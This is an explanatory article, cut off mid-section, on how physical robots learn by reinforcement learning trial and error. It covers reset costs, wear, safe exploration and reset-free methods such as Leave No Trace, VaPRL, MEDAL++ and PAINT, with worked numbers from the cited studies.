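# Robot learning by trial and error on physical hardware: repeated attempts, human resets, breakage and safety

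## Why a learning robot needs so many attempts, and what each one costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. In robotics, it is an alternative to programming each movement by hand. Engineers specify what counts as success, and the robot learns through practice how to achieve it. Physical robots have been learning this way since at least 1992. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) lists a wheeled robot that learned to push boxes that year, an arm that learned to fit a peg into a hole in 1994 and a helicopter flight controller from 2001.

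Practice on hardware is slow and expensive, and much of the expense has little to do with the learning algorithm. The arm can only practice in real time, its parts wear, and somebody has to pick up the things it drops.

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written, but Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that no comparable public stock of good robot data exists. Developers usually rely instead on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task through the robot. Each one takes up the time of both a robot and a person, and demonstrations don't cover every situation a robot may meet. The strongest recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, note that a slight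 change in lighting, in an object's appearance or in the layout of the scene can make such a model fail. Practice lets a robot learn from those failures without a new demonstration for each.

### An arm learning to insert a plug

A robot arm on a laboratory bench might, for example, have to push a plug into a socket. Ten times a second, a program reads the camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement. The program chooses each movement using a learned rule, called the policy, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Before training, the policy may be close to random, so the arm waves the plug about near the socket.

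The reward is a number that scores the result of an attempt. For the plug, the obvious choice is 1 if it is in the socket at the end and 0 if it is not. This is measured by a success detector, which may be a few lines of code that check whether a lamp has lit, or a trained model that classifies the camera image. An attempt, also called an "episode", runs from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. After each attempt or batch of attempts, the algorithm changes the policy to make movements that led to reward more likely.

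That only works if the arm sometimes tries something new. An arm that always repeated the best approach so far would never discover that tilting the plug slightly before pressing works better. Trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them is called exploration. Exploration causes much of the trouble with hardware, because an action with an unknown result may bend a pin.

A single 0 at the end of a 20-second attempt carries very little information. The arm has carried out 200 commands by then. Was the grip crooked from the start, or did the arm press a moment too early? Many algorithms deal with this by training a second model, the value function or critic, which estimates how much future reward follows from a situation or an action. In the usual notation, Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in situation s, and training pushes it towards

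Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, the push that seats the plug is worth 1. The movement that lined the plug up just before is worth 0.9 and the one before that 0.81, although neither earned any reward itself. Credit for the success travels backwards step by step, and the arm can then prefer a good alignment to a bad one before the attempt is over.

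The estimates must be based on failures as well as successes. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, a retrospective on robot experiments at Google, Ibarz and colleagues (2021) explain that a poor policy produces almost nothing but failures, and a critic cannot learn to rank actions from such data. As a rule of thumb, they let a policy collect its own training data only once it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

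### The reset that textbooks take for granted

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that every attempt starts from a situation drawn from the same fixed set, however the previous attempt ended. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the scene is a collection of numbers in memory and one line of code restores it. *RL for Robots*, a lecture in Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning, shows such a line beside the remark "Only in simulation!"

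After a robot tries to insert a plug, the plug may be behind the socket, or its cable may be wrapped around the gripper. Returning the robot and the objects to a state from which the next attempt can start is called a reset. If a person does this, usually by reaching into the robot's workspace, it is a manual reset. The Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on autonomous practice, puts the frequency of manual resets at up to once a minute.

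Ordinary algorithms do badly when a robot starts each attempt wherever the last one ended, even in simulation. In one of the laboratory's tests, a simulated fish had to swim to a target, and the learned policy got substantially worse as the interval between resets grew from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. The fish tended to stay where reward was high and explored too little elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in two large pretrained models, again in simulation, on 16 tasks of the form "put this object on that receptacle". When the scene was reset before every task, both models reached 65% success. Success fell to 37% and 25% with a reset every four tasks, and to 0% and 2% with one every 32 tasks. This was partly because the objects drifted. Each task started with the objects where the previous one had left them, and eventually something fell off the table or came to rest beyond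 the arm's reach. The robot cannot undo this by itself, so it is called an irreversible state. Every later attempt at the affected task earns 0, which gives the robot nothing to learn from.

Some resets were more useful than others. One model's success rate rose from 14% to 64% when the simulator restored the scene as soon as an object left the table or the workspace, and the advantage held when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. But a simulator has the exact position of each object. On hardware, the problem must first be detected, and Ibarz and colleagues ask how a robot can tell from a camera image that an object has fallen out of its bin.

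The robot cannot always do its own resets. Putting things back is a series of tasks, which may be harder than the one it is learning. A robot learning to screw a cap onto a bottle, for example, must unscrew the cap before each new attempt. Welding and cutting cannot be undone, so each attempt needs fresh material.

So a person resets the scene between attempts, and where they place the object can affect how hard the next attempt is. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the routine for two tasks, lifting an object and hanging one up. The experimenters returned the object to the centre of the starting area until the robot first succeeded, then moved it outwards a little at each reset. If they reached the edge before training ended, they worked across the area from top left to bottom right.

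### Counting the attempts

If an untrained policy has a probability p of getting the plug in on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At a success rate of one in a hundred, that is 100 attempts. If each attempt takes 20 seconds for the motion and 40 for a person to free the plug, lay it down and step back, the first success takes 100 minutes on average, about 67 of them human work.

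Some runs will be much unluckier. The chance of 299 failures in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so one run in twenty would still have earned no reward after five hours. Kober and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded only for complete success may receive that reward too rarely to learn the task within the machine's lifetime. One remedy is to reward partial progress, such as bringing the plug closer to the socket, but a robot can sometimes earn that reward without doing the task. Kober and colleagues give the example of bouncing a ball on a racket, where a robot rewarded for getting the ball near a target height may just lift the racket with the ball lying on it.

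A more common remedy now is to start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, began with a pretrained VLA and, where it could not do a task well enough, trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40% of the time, or once every two and a half attempts on average. Practice then brought the model to 30 successes out of 30 on each of eight tasks, including plugging in a string of lights, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. The runs lasted 8,000 to 20,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 13 to 33 minutes of motion, so the 19.1 minutes appear to leave out the resets, some of which people still did by hand.

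The first success does not show which of the 200 commands mattered. The algorithm needs many attempts that differ in small ways before it can separate the effect of a crooked grip from that of an early push. A policy trained only with the plug lying straight in front of the socket may fail when the plug lies at an angle or the cable pulls from the other side, and each such variation requires more practice. According to Stanford's lecture, a skill such as grasping a mug takes several thousand trials. Temperature and wear also change how the robot moves, so Kober and colleagues doubted that learning on a robot would ever completely settle.

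Finally, testing whether the policy works also takes many attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a single failure. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n attempts without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. At a minute per attempt, the test takes five hours, with three hours and twenty minutes of manual resets, and the policy has to stay fixed throughout. A test that allows one failure takes 473 attempts.

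Published tests are usually much shorter. Dong and colleagues report 30 successes in 30 attempts on each of eight tasks. This is a strong result for 19 minutes of data, but at the same confidence it supports only a failure rate below about 10% on any one task. Pooling the tasks gives 240 successes and an upper limit of about 1.2% on their average failure rate, but the limit for the plug task alone is still about 10%.

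### Google's grasping robots

Two experiments at Google show how robots can learn when attempts are easy to repeat. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and recorded about 800,000 attempts at picking objects out of a bin. They trained a network to predict from the camera image whether a given gripper movement would end in a successful grasp. This network is similar to the value function above but simpler, and they discuss their method as a type of reinforcement learning.

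Grasping is a relatively easy task to start learning. Completely random movements succeeded on 10% to 30% of attempts, so the first success came quickly, but improving from there took a great deal of data. In a test on unfamiliar objects, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed on 52.5% of its first ten grasps from a full bin. The failure rate was 30% with a quarter of the data, 25% with half, and 10% with all of it. Each percentage is based on only 40 grasps, so the values are rough, but failures clearly fell as the amount of data grew.

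In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to grasping, using seven robot arms and 580,000 attempts. An attempt earned 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each step. To choose a movement, the program scored 64 random candidates with the value function, drew 64 more resembling the best six, and took the best of those. Trained on the stored attempts alone, the system grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Training on another 28,000 attempts, collected while the policy was improving, raised this to 96%. The test protocol called for 102 grasps on each of the seven robots, far more than most robotics researchers could run.

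Almost none of these attempts needed a manual reset, because dropping an object back into the bin set up the next attempt. In the earlier experiment, the arm lifted whatever it had caught, photographed the bin, opened its gripper and photographed the bin again. If the two pictures differed, the gripper had been holding something. The dropped object landed among the others in a new position, and the bin's sloping sides kept objects from wedging in the corners. Any heap of objects is a suitable starting point for a robot learning to grasp, so the bin was also ready for another try after a failed attempt. People only turned the system on and exchanged the objects for variety. In the later experiment, they exchanged the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms running unattended at night and at weekends.

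If each of those 580,000 attempts had needed the plug's 40-second manual reset, the resets would have taken about 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work.

The bin's reset was only partial, however. When Kalashnikov and colleagues had a robot empty the bin completely, the last few small objects often got stuck in a corner that the gripper could not reach. The arrangement also suits few other tasks. A plug pushed into a socket, for example, has to be pulled out before the next attempt, which a slope cannot do. Ibarz and colleagues describe two experiments that relied on people for resets. In one, a person kept returning a puck to a spot where the robot's hockey stick could hit it. In the other, a person carried a walking robot back each time it reached the end of a five-metre space. Both experiments stopped after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials, when the people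 doing the resets began to feel back pain. Resets explain only part of the difference in scale between these experiments and Google's grasping project, which also had more robots and more time.

### Four costs

Each attempt takes robot time and human attention, wears or breaks equipment, and can endanger people. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) groups robot time, wear and human attention as the physical cost of practice, and reports finding no earlier work that weighed all three when choosing what a robot should practise next. Danger to people should be counted too, because a manual reset puts someone's hands where the arm moves.

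Most obviously, each attempt takes up robot time. Kober and colleagues observed, under the heading "Curse of Real-World Samples", that nobody can speed up a task on a real robot the way a simulator can run faster than real time. Using more robots helps, but they cost money. Robot time also includes the hours when the robot is idle during resets and repairs, and Kober and colleagues note that repairs involve long waits.

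Human attention goes to manual resets, general watching, and takeovers, in which a person steers the robot during an attempt to correct it or prevent harm. Takeovers are worth counting separately because they can decline while resets do not. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the human operator corrected the arm often at first and eventually not at all. But even a policy that inserts a plug successfully every time leaves it in the socket, and a person or a machine has to pull it out before the next attempt. According to Ibarz and colleagues, most robot learning up to 2021 had one person closely watching one robot. Google's grasping team reached one operator for seven robots.

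Wear and breakage affect the results as well as the budget. The gripper fingers in the 2016 experiment wore down unevenly until the robots looked different from one another. Ibarz and colleagues later traced a consistent 5% drop in one grasping policy's performance to finger wear, after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. Exploration adds to the damage because the simplest method, adding random noise to each command, causes jerks that can ruin a gearbox. Successful behavior can also wear out a robot. Kober and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot that scores well by hitting the ball very hard, which shortens the robot's life.

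Engineers commonly respond with fixed limits. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenters restricted the gripper to a modestly enlarged version of the range it had covered in the demonstrations. If it left that range, the attempt ended with a reward of 0. For the hanging task, they also made the space under the metal hook off limits, because the arm would have hit the hook there.

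Such limits are a simple form of safe exploration, which means keeping harmful outcomes below a stated level during learning as well as after it. Kober and colleagues called it a key issue for robots in 2013 and complained that the wider field often neglected it. Amodei and colleagues made it one of their research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that badly chosen actions may destroy the robot or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and that the common exploration methods do nothing to avoid this, since they pick actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically. Hard-coded rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A person can be asked to approve risky actions, but there may be too many, or they may come too fast to judge. In the plug example, the arm receives ten commands a second, which is too many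 and too fast for anyone to vet. A person who reaches in to free the plug also depends on the arm being stopped, whatever the policy has learned.

Reducing one of these problems can easily make another worse. A tight boundary protects the gripper, but Ibarz and colleagues found that overly strict constraints restrict exploration and can slow learning, so the robot needs more attempts. Moving the attempts into a simulator avoids all four problems until the policy has to run on a physical arm. Small errors in the simulation can then add up to a large loss of performance, known as the sim-to-real gap. Running robots unattended frees people from watching them, but then nobody is there to notice when something goes wrong. At Google, the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, and the robots kept collecting images that were too dark to use.

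## Leave No Trace: learning to undo each attempt

A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket can also learn to take it out before the next attempt, so a person doesn't have to. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies side by side, one to do the task and one to put the scene back. It also used the second policy's estimates to stop an attempt before the robot reached a situation it could not get out of.

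Han, Levine and Abbeel had already trained forward and reset policies in 2015, but their method switched to the reset policy only after an attempt had failed, while Leave No Trace switches before that happens. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it only in simulation, where manual resets take no physical work and are easy to count.

### Two policies and an abort rule

The forward policy gets the usual task reward, while the reset policy gets a reward for reaching states like those where attempts begin. For a simulated runner, that means standing upright near the starting point. In the plug example, it would mean putting the plug back on the bench in front of the socket.

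The forward policy acts up to a time limit, then the reset policy acts up to its own limit, and the next attempt begins wherever the robot ends up. Both policies can learn from all the recorded movements, whichever policy was in control. To avoid manual resets entirely, the robot needs at least one way of completing the task that it can undo. This is possible when plugging in a lamp, for example, but not when welding.

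The reset policy has its own critic. The estimate Q_reset(s, a) is the reset reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then tries to go back. The program computes this number for each action that the forward policy proposes, before the robot carries it out. If

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

the program discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

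If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back, and a threshold of 0.4 rules out any action with less than a 40% chance of doing so. Suppose the arm is holding the plug past the edge of the bench and the forward policy proposes opening the gripper. The plug would land on the floor, out of reach, so a well-trained critic estimates the chance of a reset as near 0. The gripper stays shut, and the reset policy carries the plug back.

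Most of the experiments used a different scale. Each step earned a reward between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total could approach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The usual threshold was 10. On this scale, a low estimate can also mean that the reset is slow. A reset policy that was certain to get back after n steps, with no reward on the way and full reward from then on, would score 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 10 at n = 230.

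The threshold is fixed, but the region it permits expands during training. As the reset policy learns to return from more places, more actions pass the test and the forward policy can explore further. Eysenbach and colleagues present this as a replacement for handwritten safety rules, which multiply as tasks get more complex. For instance, a rule that a robot should never hit itself needs an exception for clapping.

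### Uncertain estimates and the call for a person

A critic's estimates can be badly wrong for situations that are rare or absent in its training data. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of critics, usually 20, that started from different random settings. Their estimates tend to agree only where there is plenty of data. The program can abort when the lowest estimate is under the threshold (pessimistic), when the average is (realist), or only when all the estimates are (optimistic).

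In a small grid world, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule. With the other two, it failed to solve the task when the threshold was high, because they blocked too many moves. In the larger simulations the choice of rule made little difference, and most runs used the pessimistic one. Having more than one critic mattered more. With a single critic, an arm learning to push a puck to a target still needed many manual resets and never learned the task. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps mainly because its estimates are less biased in new situations, whichever rule combines them.

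Some attempts still end in an irreversible state. The program cannot detect this directly, so it calls for a manual reset after the reset policy fails N times in a row to reach an acceptable starting state. If N is small, people will sometimes reset scenes that the robot could have fixed on its next try, but a larger N leaves the robot stuck for longer, learning nothing, when the state is irreversible.

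### What the simulations showed

One experiment tested whether a reset policy was necessary. A simulated robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, with no manual resets. With only a forward policy, the robot caught the ball at some point and then kept it in the cup, since that earned the maximum reward. It never learned to catch the ball from below. With a reset policy that let the ball drop again, the robot could practise the catch and learned it.

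In two other tasks, the robot could make mistakes it couldn't undo. The arm could knock the puck out of its reach, and a running robot could fall off a 14-metre-long cliff. On the puck task, Leave No Trace learned more slowly than the standard method but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. On the cliff task, it used about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, probably because the robot trained with the standard method spent much of its practice time at the bottom waiting for a reset.

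Changing either setting could reduce manual resets, sometimes with a loss of reward. In the grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed. On the puck task, raising it from the usual 10 to 80 cut resets by a third with nearly the same reward. Allowing only one failed reset before calling for help led to 64% fewer manual resets than the standard method. Allowing four increased the total reduction to about 86%, but reduced the reward by up to a quarter.

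The most surprising result came from swapping the two policies' roles in a peg-insertion task, so that the forward policy removed the peg and the reset policy put it back. Each round began with the peg in the hole, and the system aborted the removal as soon as reinsertion looked doubtful. The reset policy therefore practised first from a few millimetres away and then from gradually further out, and it learned to insert the peg. A policy that practised only insertion, with someone moving the peg out of the hole after each attempt, never improved.

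The grid-world figure is the median of ten runs. The other results come from five runs per setting, and Eysenbach and colleagues took the median over only the runs that solved the task. Excluding failed runs makes a method look better than it is, but they report that in most experiments no runs failed.

### Being able to go back is not the same as doing no harm

Eysenbach and colleagues start from the intuition that actions are safe if the robot can reverse them. This criterion rules out many failures, such as dropping the plug on the floor or falling over and being unable to get up, without anyone having to list them in advance.

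The protection is weakest at the start of training, when the critic has learned least. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. On hardware, the robot may have to drop a plug on the floor before it learns not to, and a first mistake that breaks the gripper does much more harm. The method also treats all manual resets equally, so nudging a block out of reach counts the same as breaking a wine glass. The researchers suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but did not test this.

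The critic can also wrongly give a harmless region a low value. The abort rule then keeps the robot out, so it collects no data there that could correct the mistake. The grid-world runs that failed under the two stricter rules had a problem of this kind.

Even with a perfect critic, the method would have a more basic limit, because the reset reward measures only how close the robot and the objects are to where they started. An arm can press hard enough to bend a pin in the plug, then put the plug back on the bench and earn the full reset reward. It can also hit somebody's hand and then return to its starting position. The reward also misses gearbox wear, which doesn't show up on camera. The abort rule checks only the forward policy, so nothing checks the robot's movements while the reset policy is in control and still learning. Recovery RL, a later method, trains a critic on the probability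 of the harmful event itself.

A physical robot would also need a way to tell whether a reset had worked. The simulator gave exact positions, but Eysenbach and colleagues expected it to be hard to judge from noisy camera images whether two scenes match.

### Where should the robot return to?

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that Leave No Trace assumed too much for a real workbench: an exact reward function, a reliable test of whether a reset had succeeded, and a person to step in after repeated failures. They also questioned its aim of returning the robot to the same place each time, because a robot that practises from a narrow set of situations may fail when it later starts from somewhere else.

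The R3L system replaces the reset policy with a perturbation policy, which disturbs the scene and is rewarded for reaching situations the robot has seldom seen. The perturbation and task policies alternate, each running for a fixed number of steps, so every attempt at the task starts from a different arrangement. A classifier trained on images of the finished task supplies the task policy's reward.

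Zhu and colleagues ran it on a physical hand with three fingers and nine joints, using one camera. After collecting the example images, they left the hand unattended. It learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target in 17 hours, and to slide abacus beads to within 2 cm of their targets in 5 hours. The resulting policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while a version without the perturbation policy failed from most. But neither task had an irreversible state, because the valve stays on its mount and the beads stay on their rod. Zhu and colleagues tested a loose object only in simulation and left safe operation to future work.

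VaPRL, from Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, sends the robot back only part of the way. Early in training, an attempt that begins at the original starting point will almost certainly fail, so travelling all the way back wastes time. The program instead picks the situation s nearest to the original start for which

V(s, g) ≥ ε

where V(s, g) is the estimated value of trying to reach the goal g from s, and ε is a fixed threshold. A robot learning to close a door might first practise with the door almost shut. As the policy improves, the condition holds for wider and wider angles, until the robot is practising from the original start. This resembles what happened by accident in the peg experiment of Leave No Trace, but here the program chooses the distance deliberately.

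In three simulated tasks, VaPRL learned with 500 to 1,000 times fewer resets than standard training, or fewer than 20 in total. The researchers set those ratios in advance, for example by allowing a reset every 200,000 steps instead of every 200 in a mug-moving task. On that task, VaPRL even beat standard training. Sharma and colleagues also gave it a few recorded demonstrations in both directions and restricted it to reversible tasks. They proposed walls around the workspace for cases where an object might otherwise move out of reach.

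### The peg that nobody could insert

By late 2021 there were several methods for learning with few resets, each with its own test tasks. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested them on a common set of six simulated tasks called EARL, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They estimated that a physical robot on this schedule would need a person to intervene once every few hours or days. The table gives final scores, where 1 is perfect, for the three tasks with a success-or-failure reward, averaged over five runs.

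| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, reset before every attempt | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "forward and backward" row is the basic scheme of Leave No Trace. It turned complete failure into complete success on the door, where undoing the task means opening the door again, but it did not improve results on the peg. This differs from the earlier peg result, but the tasks were also different. In EARL, the robot had to pick the peg up from the table before inserting it, whereas Leave No Trace began each round with the peg already in the hole.

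Sharma and colleagues found that the robots stayed near the start and the goal when resets were frequent, but drifted away when they were not. In the peg task, the peg ended up stuck around the box that contained the hole. The researchers also found a separate reason why standard algorithms fail when resets are rare. A critic learns each value estimate from the next one, so with 100,000 steps between resets, errors can pass along a chain of 100,000 estimates. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps restored the performance of a simulated running robot, which can keep improving its gait without ever going back. The same fix did not work for the simulated fish mentioned earlier, which had to leave its target before it could practise reaching it again.

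One advantage of rare resets was that the robot saw more starting positions in training, because it had to continue from wherever it ended up. When the experimenters started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with constant resets lost 37.4% of its performance, compared with 14.3% for the forward-backward policy and 2% for VaPRL's.

### Thirty hours on a real arm

In *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues applied forward and backward policies to a physical Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and two cameras. They called the system MEDAL++. For each task, they first steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it. The arm then practised for 30 hours.

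Two learned classifiers replaced the measurements that a simulator provides. One compares the camera image with the last frames of the demonstrations and supplies the task reward. The other rewards the backward policy for reaching situations that resemble any part of the demonstrations except the end. Some attempts therefore begin near the goal and others far from it, as in VaPRL, and the arm stays in the part of the workspace relevant to the task.

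Sharma and colleagues compared the practised policies with policies that only imitated the 50 forward demonstrations, using 50 trials each. Practice raised success at grasping a cube from 85% to 100% when the cube lay where it had in the demonstrations, and from 8% to 82% when it lay elsewhere. Success also rose from 26% to 62% at hanging a cloth on a hook, from 12% to 46% at covering a bowl with a cloth, and from 4% to 52% at inserting a soft peg. In the cloth-hanging task, the practised policy tried again after a missed grasp, while the imitating policy tended to carry on with the memorised motion.

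The experimenters reset the scene repeatedly for the first half hour, to vary the data, and then about once an hour. They left the arm alone for several hours at a time. The Stanford AI Lab gives an upper figure of one manual reset a minute. At that rate, 30 hours of practice would have needed 1,800 resets.

This is good evidence that a learned reset can work outside a simulator, but weaker evidence that learning one is the best use of the time. The comparison policy had only the forward demonstrations, so the experiment does not show what a person could have achieved with more time demonstrating. A 52% success rate is also far from reliable, and each score comes from the best of several saved versions of the policy, which inflates the numbers somewhat. The experimenters again assumed that the tasks were reversible, and warned that the robot could still get stuck in one place and need a person's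 help.

### Recognising when help is needed

Leave No Trace calls a person when the reset policy keeps failing. Early in training, however, the policy fails in many scenes that a better policy could restore. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether any sequence of actions could get the robot back, which is a more useful test. Their method, PAINT, calls for a reset when the predicted chance that a state is reversible is below 50%.

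The classifier needs labelled examples, and labelling every moment of a long run would take more work than the resets it saves. But once the plug is on the floor, every later moment is irreversible too, so a run changes from reversible to irreversible at most once. A person can find that point by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks.

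PAINT also uses the labels to discourage the mistake. It treats an irreversible state as a place where the robot earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward at every step, forever. The value of an action that leads there is then

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest ordinary reward and ε is a small extra penalty. If R_min is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this comes to −10, well below the value of any action that keeps the robot in play.

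In simulation, PAINT learned the mug and peg tasks with 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace needed many more. A forward-backward method with no rule for calling a person used only 10 resets but made no meaningful progress, so a low reset count alone does not show that a method works. PAINT's count leaves out the labels, about 1,000 for the mug and 2,100 for the peg. A simulator can generate these automatically, but on hardware a person would have to provide them, which Xie and colleagues list as a limitation. They also note that a classifier that has not yet encountered an irreversible state may mistake the first one for a reversible state and delay the call for help.

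Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, doubted that labeling states as either reversible or irreversible is enough. A person would probably label a scene reversible if an apple was behind a bowl or at the limit of the arm's reach, since it could in principle still be retrieved, yet the robot may spend hours there without learning anything. They call such states near-irreversible and detect them from the robot's own data, without labels.

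They also argued that researchers should compare methods by how well they learn with a given number of resets, rather than aim for none. Resets give a robot variety, and a robot that never leaves one messy table may not cope with another. In a simulated task of finding objects in a home, their method beat standard training with 99.97% fewer resets, or 3 for every 10,000 that standard training used. A robot that only drives around has fewer chances to drop things, so this saving may not carry over to an arm at a bench.

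### Undoing can be as hard as doing

A reset policy also has to be learned, which can take as long as learning the task. The strongest recent evidence against learned resets comes from Wu and colleagues' 2026 simulations of pretrained robot models. Success collapsed in these simulations when resets were rare. Wu and colleagues then had one of the models practise putting the object back on the table between attempts at "put this object on that receptacle". With a full reset every 32 tasks, the model did no better than without this practice. A variant that also moved objects onto other receptacles, in the spirit of R3L, learned none of the tasks.

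They explain that putting an object back is itself a pick-and-place task, so it is about as hard to learn as the original task. The robot can also push an object off the table while practising the reset. Restoring the scene whenever an object was lost worked much better.

This is strong evidence against learned resets for pick-and-place, but weaker evidence against Leave No Trace as a whole. The test covered one model and a kind of task in which doing and undoing are almost the same movement. Pulling out a plug, by contrast, is probably much easier than lining it up to insert it. The test also lacked Leave No Trace's abort rule, which is meant to keep objects from getting lost.

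Part of the reset may need no learning. The arm's joint positions are always known, so ordinary motion planning can return the arm to its usual pose between tasks and leave the objects where they are. Resetting the arm alone raised success by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every four tasks, and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. Pretrained models were mostly trained on demonstrations that begin from a standard pose, and they do worse from any other.

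People can also help early, when the robot is least able to manage on its own. Wu and colleagues reset the scene every four tasks for the first 600,000 steps and every 32 tasks after that. The success rate reached 40%, compared with 14% when resets were rare throughout. The MEDAL++ runs also began with half an hour of frequent resets, and 50 backward demonstrations per task helped the reset policy get started.

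Yang, Moerland and colleagues reduced the amount of practice a robot needs in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024; journal version 2025). Their robot learns a model that predicts what each action will do, and trains its policies mostly inside that model. Outside the model, the robot alternates between attempting the task, returning to the start and exploring. This approach and a simpler model-based one beat earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks, without demonstrations or an external reward. Returning to the start mattered most on the three hardest tasks, where a robot that only explored spent too much time in places irrelevant to the task.

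Practice can still be of some use when undoing is hard. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models trained with a reset every four tasks did better in crowded scenes than models trained with a reset before every task. When objects touched or overlapped, one model's success rate rose from 55% to 64% with the less frequent resets. The advantage grew when the robot had to do several tasks in a row, and by the fourth task the success rate was about two to three times as high.

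Whether a learned reset is worthwhile depends on how expensive robot time is compared with human time. A robot that alternates evenly between doing a task and resetting it spends half of its practice putting things back. That may make sense for an arm that would otherwise stand idle overnight, but not for one that is expensive or wears out quickly. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues recovered some of this time by having a robot practise tasks that set up one another, so that putting things back was also practice at something useful. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) instead builds the practice loop around an agent that uses vision-language models, which take in both images and text.

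## FIND: choosing tasks that set up one another

In 2021, Gupta and colleagues let a robot hand practise for more than 60 hours without a manual reset. After each attempt, their program checked where the object had ended up and picked a task that could start from there, rather than trying to put the scene back. FIND, a system from September 2026, takes the same approach with a pretrained VLA, using a vision-language model to interpret the scene from a camera image.

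### A hand that practised with whatever it dropped

The hand was mounted on a robot arm, and together they had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The hand's main task was to turn a three-pronged object to a given angle in its palm. A hand that is still learning this often drops the object, and a person or a purpose-built mechanism would normally have to reset it after each drop.

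The team split the job into smaller tasks and wrote a rule for choosing among them:

- If the object lay more than 10 cm from the centre of the table, the hand practised pushing it back. If it had just tried that, it practised knocking the object somewhere new.
- If the object lay near the centre, the hand practised picking it up.
- If the object was in the air but the palm faced the wrong way, the hand practised flipping over.
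- If the object was in the air and the palm faced up, the hand practised turning it.

A drop in the middle of a turn therefore gave the hand another chance to practise centring and lifting. Early in training, the hand spent most of its time centring. As it improved at this, it reached the later tasks more often.

After about 60 hours, the hand turned the object to the target angle on about 70% of attempts. In a second experiment, again without help, it learned to push a pipe into a hose fitting on a wall, with a success rate above 60% after about 25 hours. In simulated comparisons with no resets, neither a forward policy paired with a learned reset policy, as in Leave No Trace, nor a policy paired with random disturbances, as in R3L, ever reached the last steps of the harder jobs, such as inserting a light bulb.

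This took considerable preparation. A motion-capture system tracked the object's exact position, and a script moved the arm during pick-up so that the robot had to learn only the finger movements. Someone also had to write the rule and choose its thresholds.

Gupta, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration-Bootstrapped Autonomous Practicing via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the handwritten rule with one derived from recordings. They spent two and a half hours steering an arm through about 500 demonstrations in a mock kitchen. From these the program worked out which arrangements of a sliding door, a cabinet door and a knob could follow one another. During practice it picked tasks that kept the eight possible arrangements evenly covered. The arm practised for over 25 hours with about one reset an hour, and its success rate at changing all three fixtures in sequence rose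 from 83% to 95%. Gupta and colleagues assumed that the robot could never get stuck for good, which is reasonable when every object is attached to the kitchen but less so for loose cubes and mugs on a table.

### How FIND picks the next task

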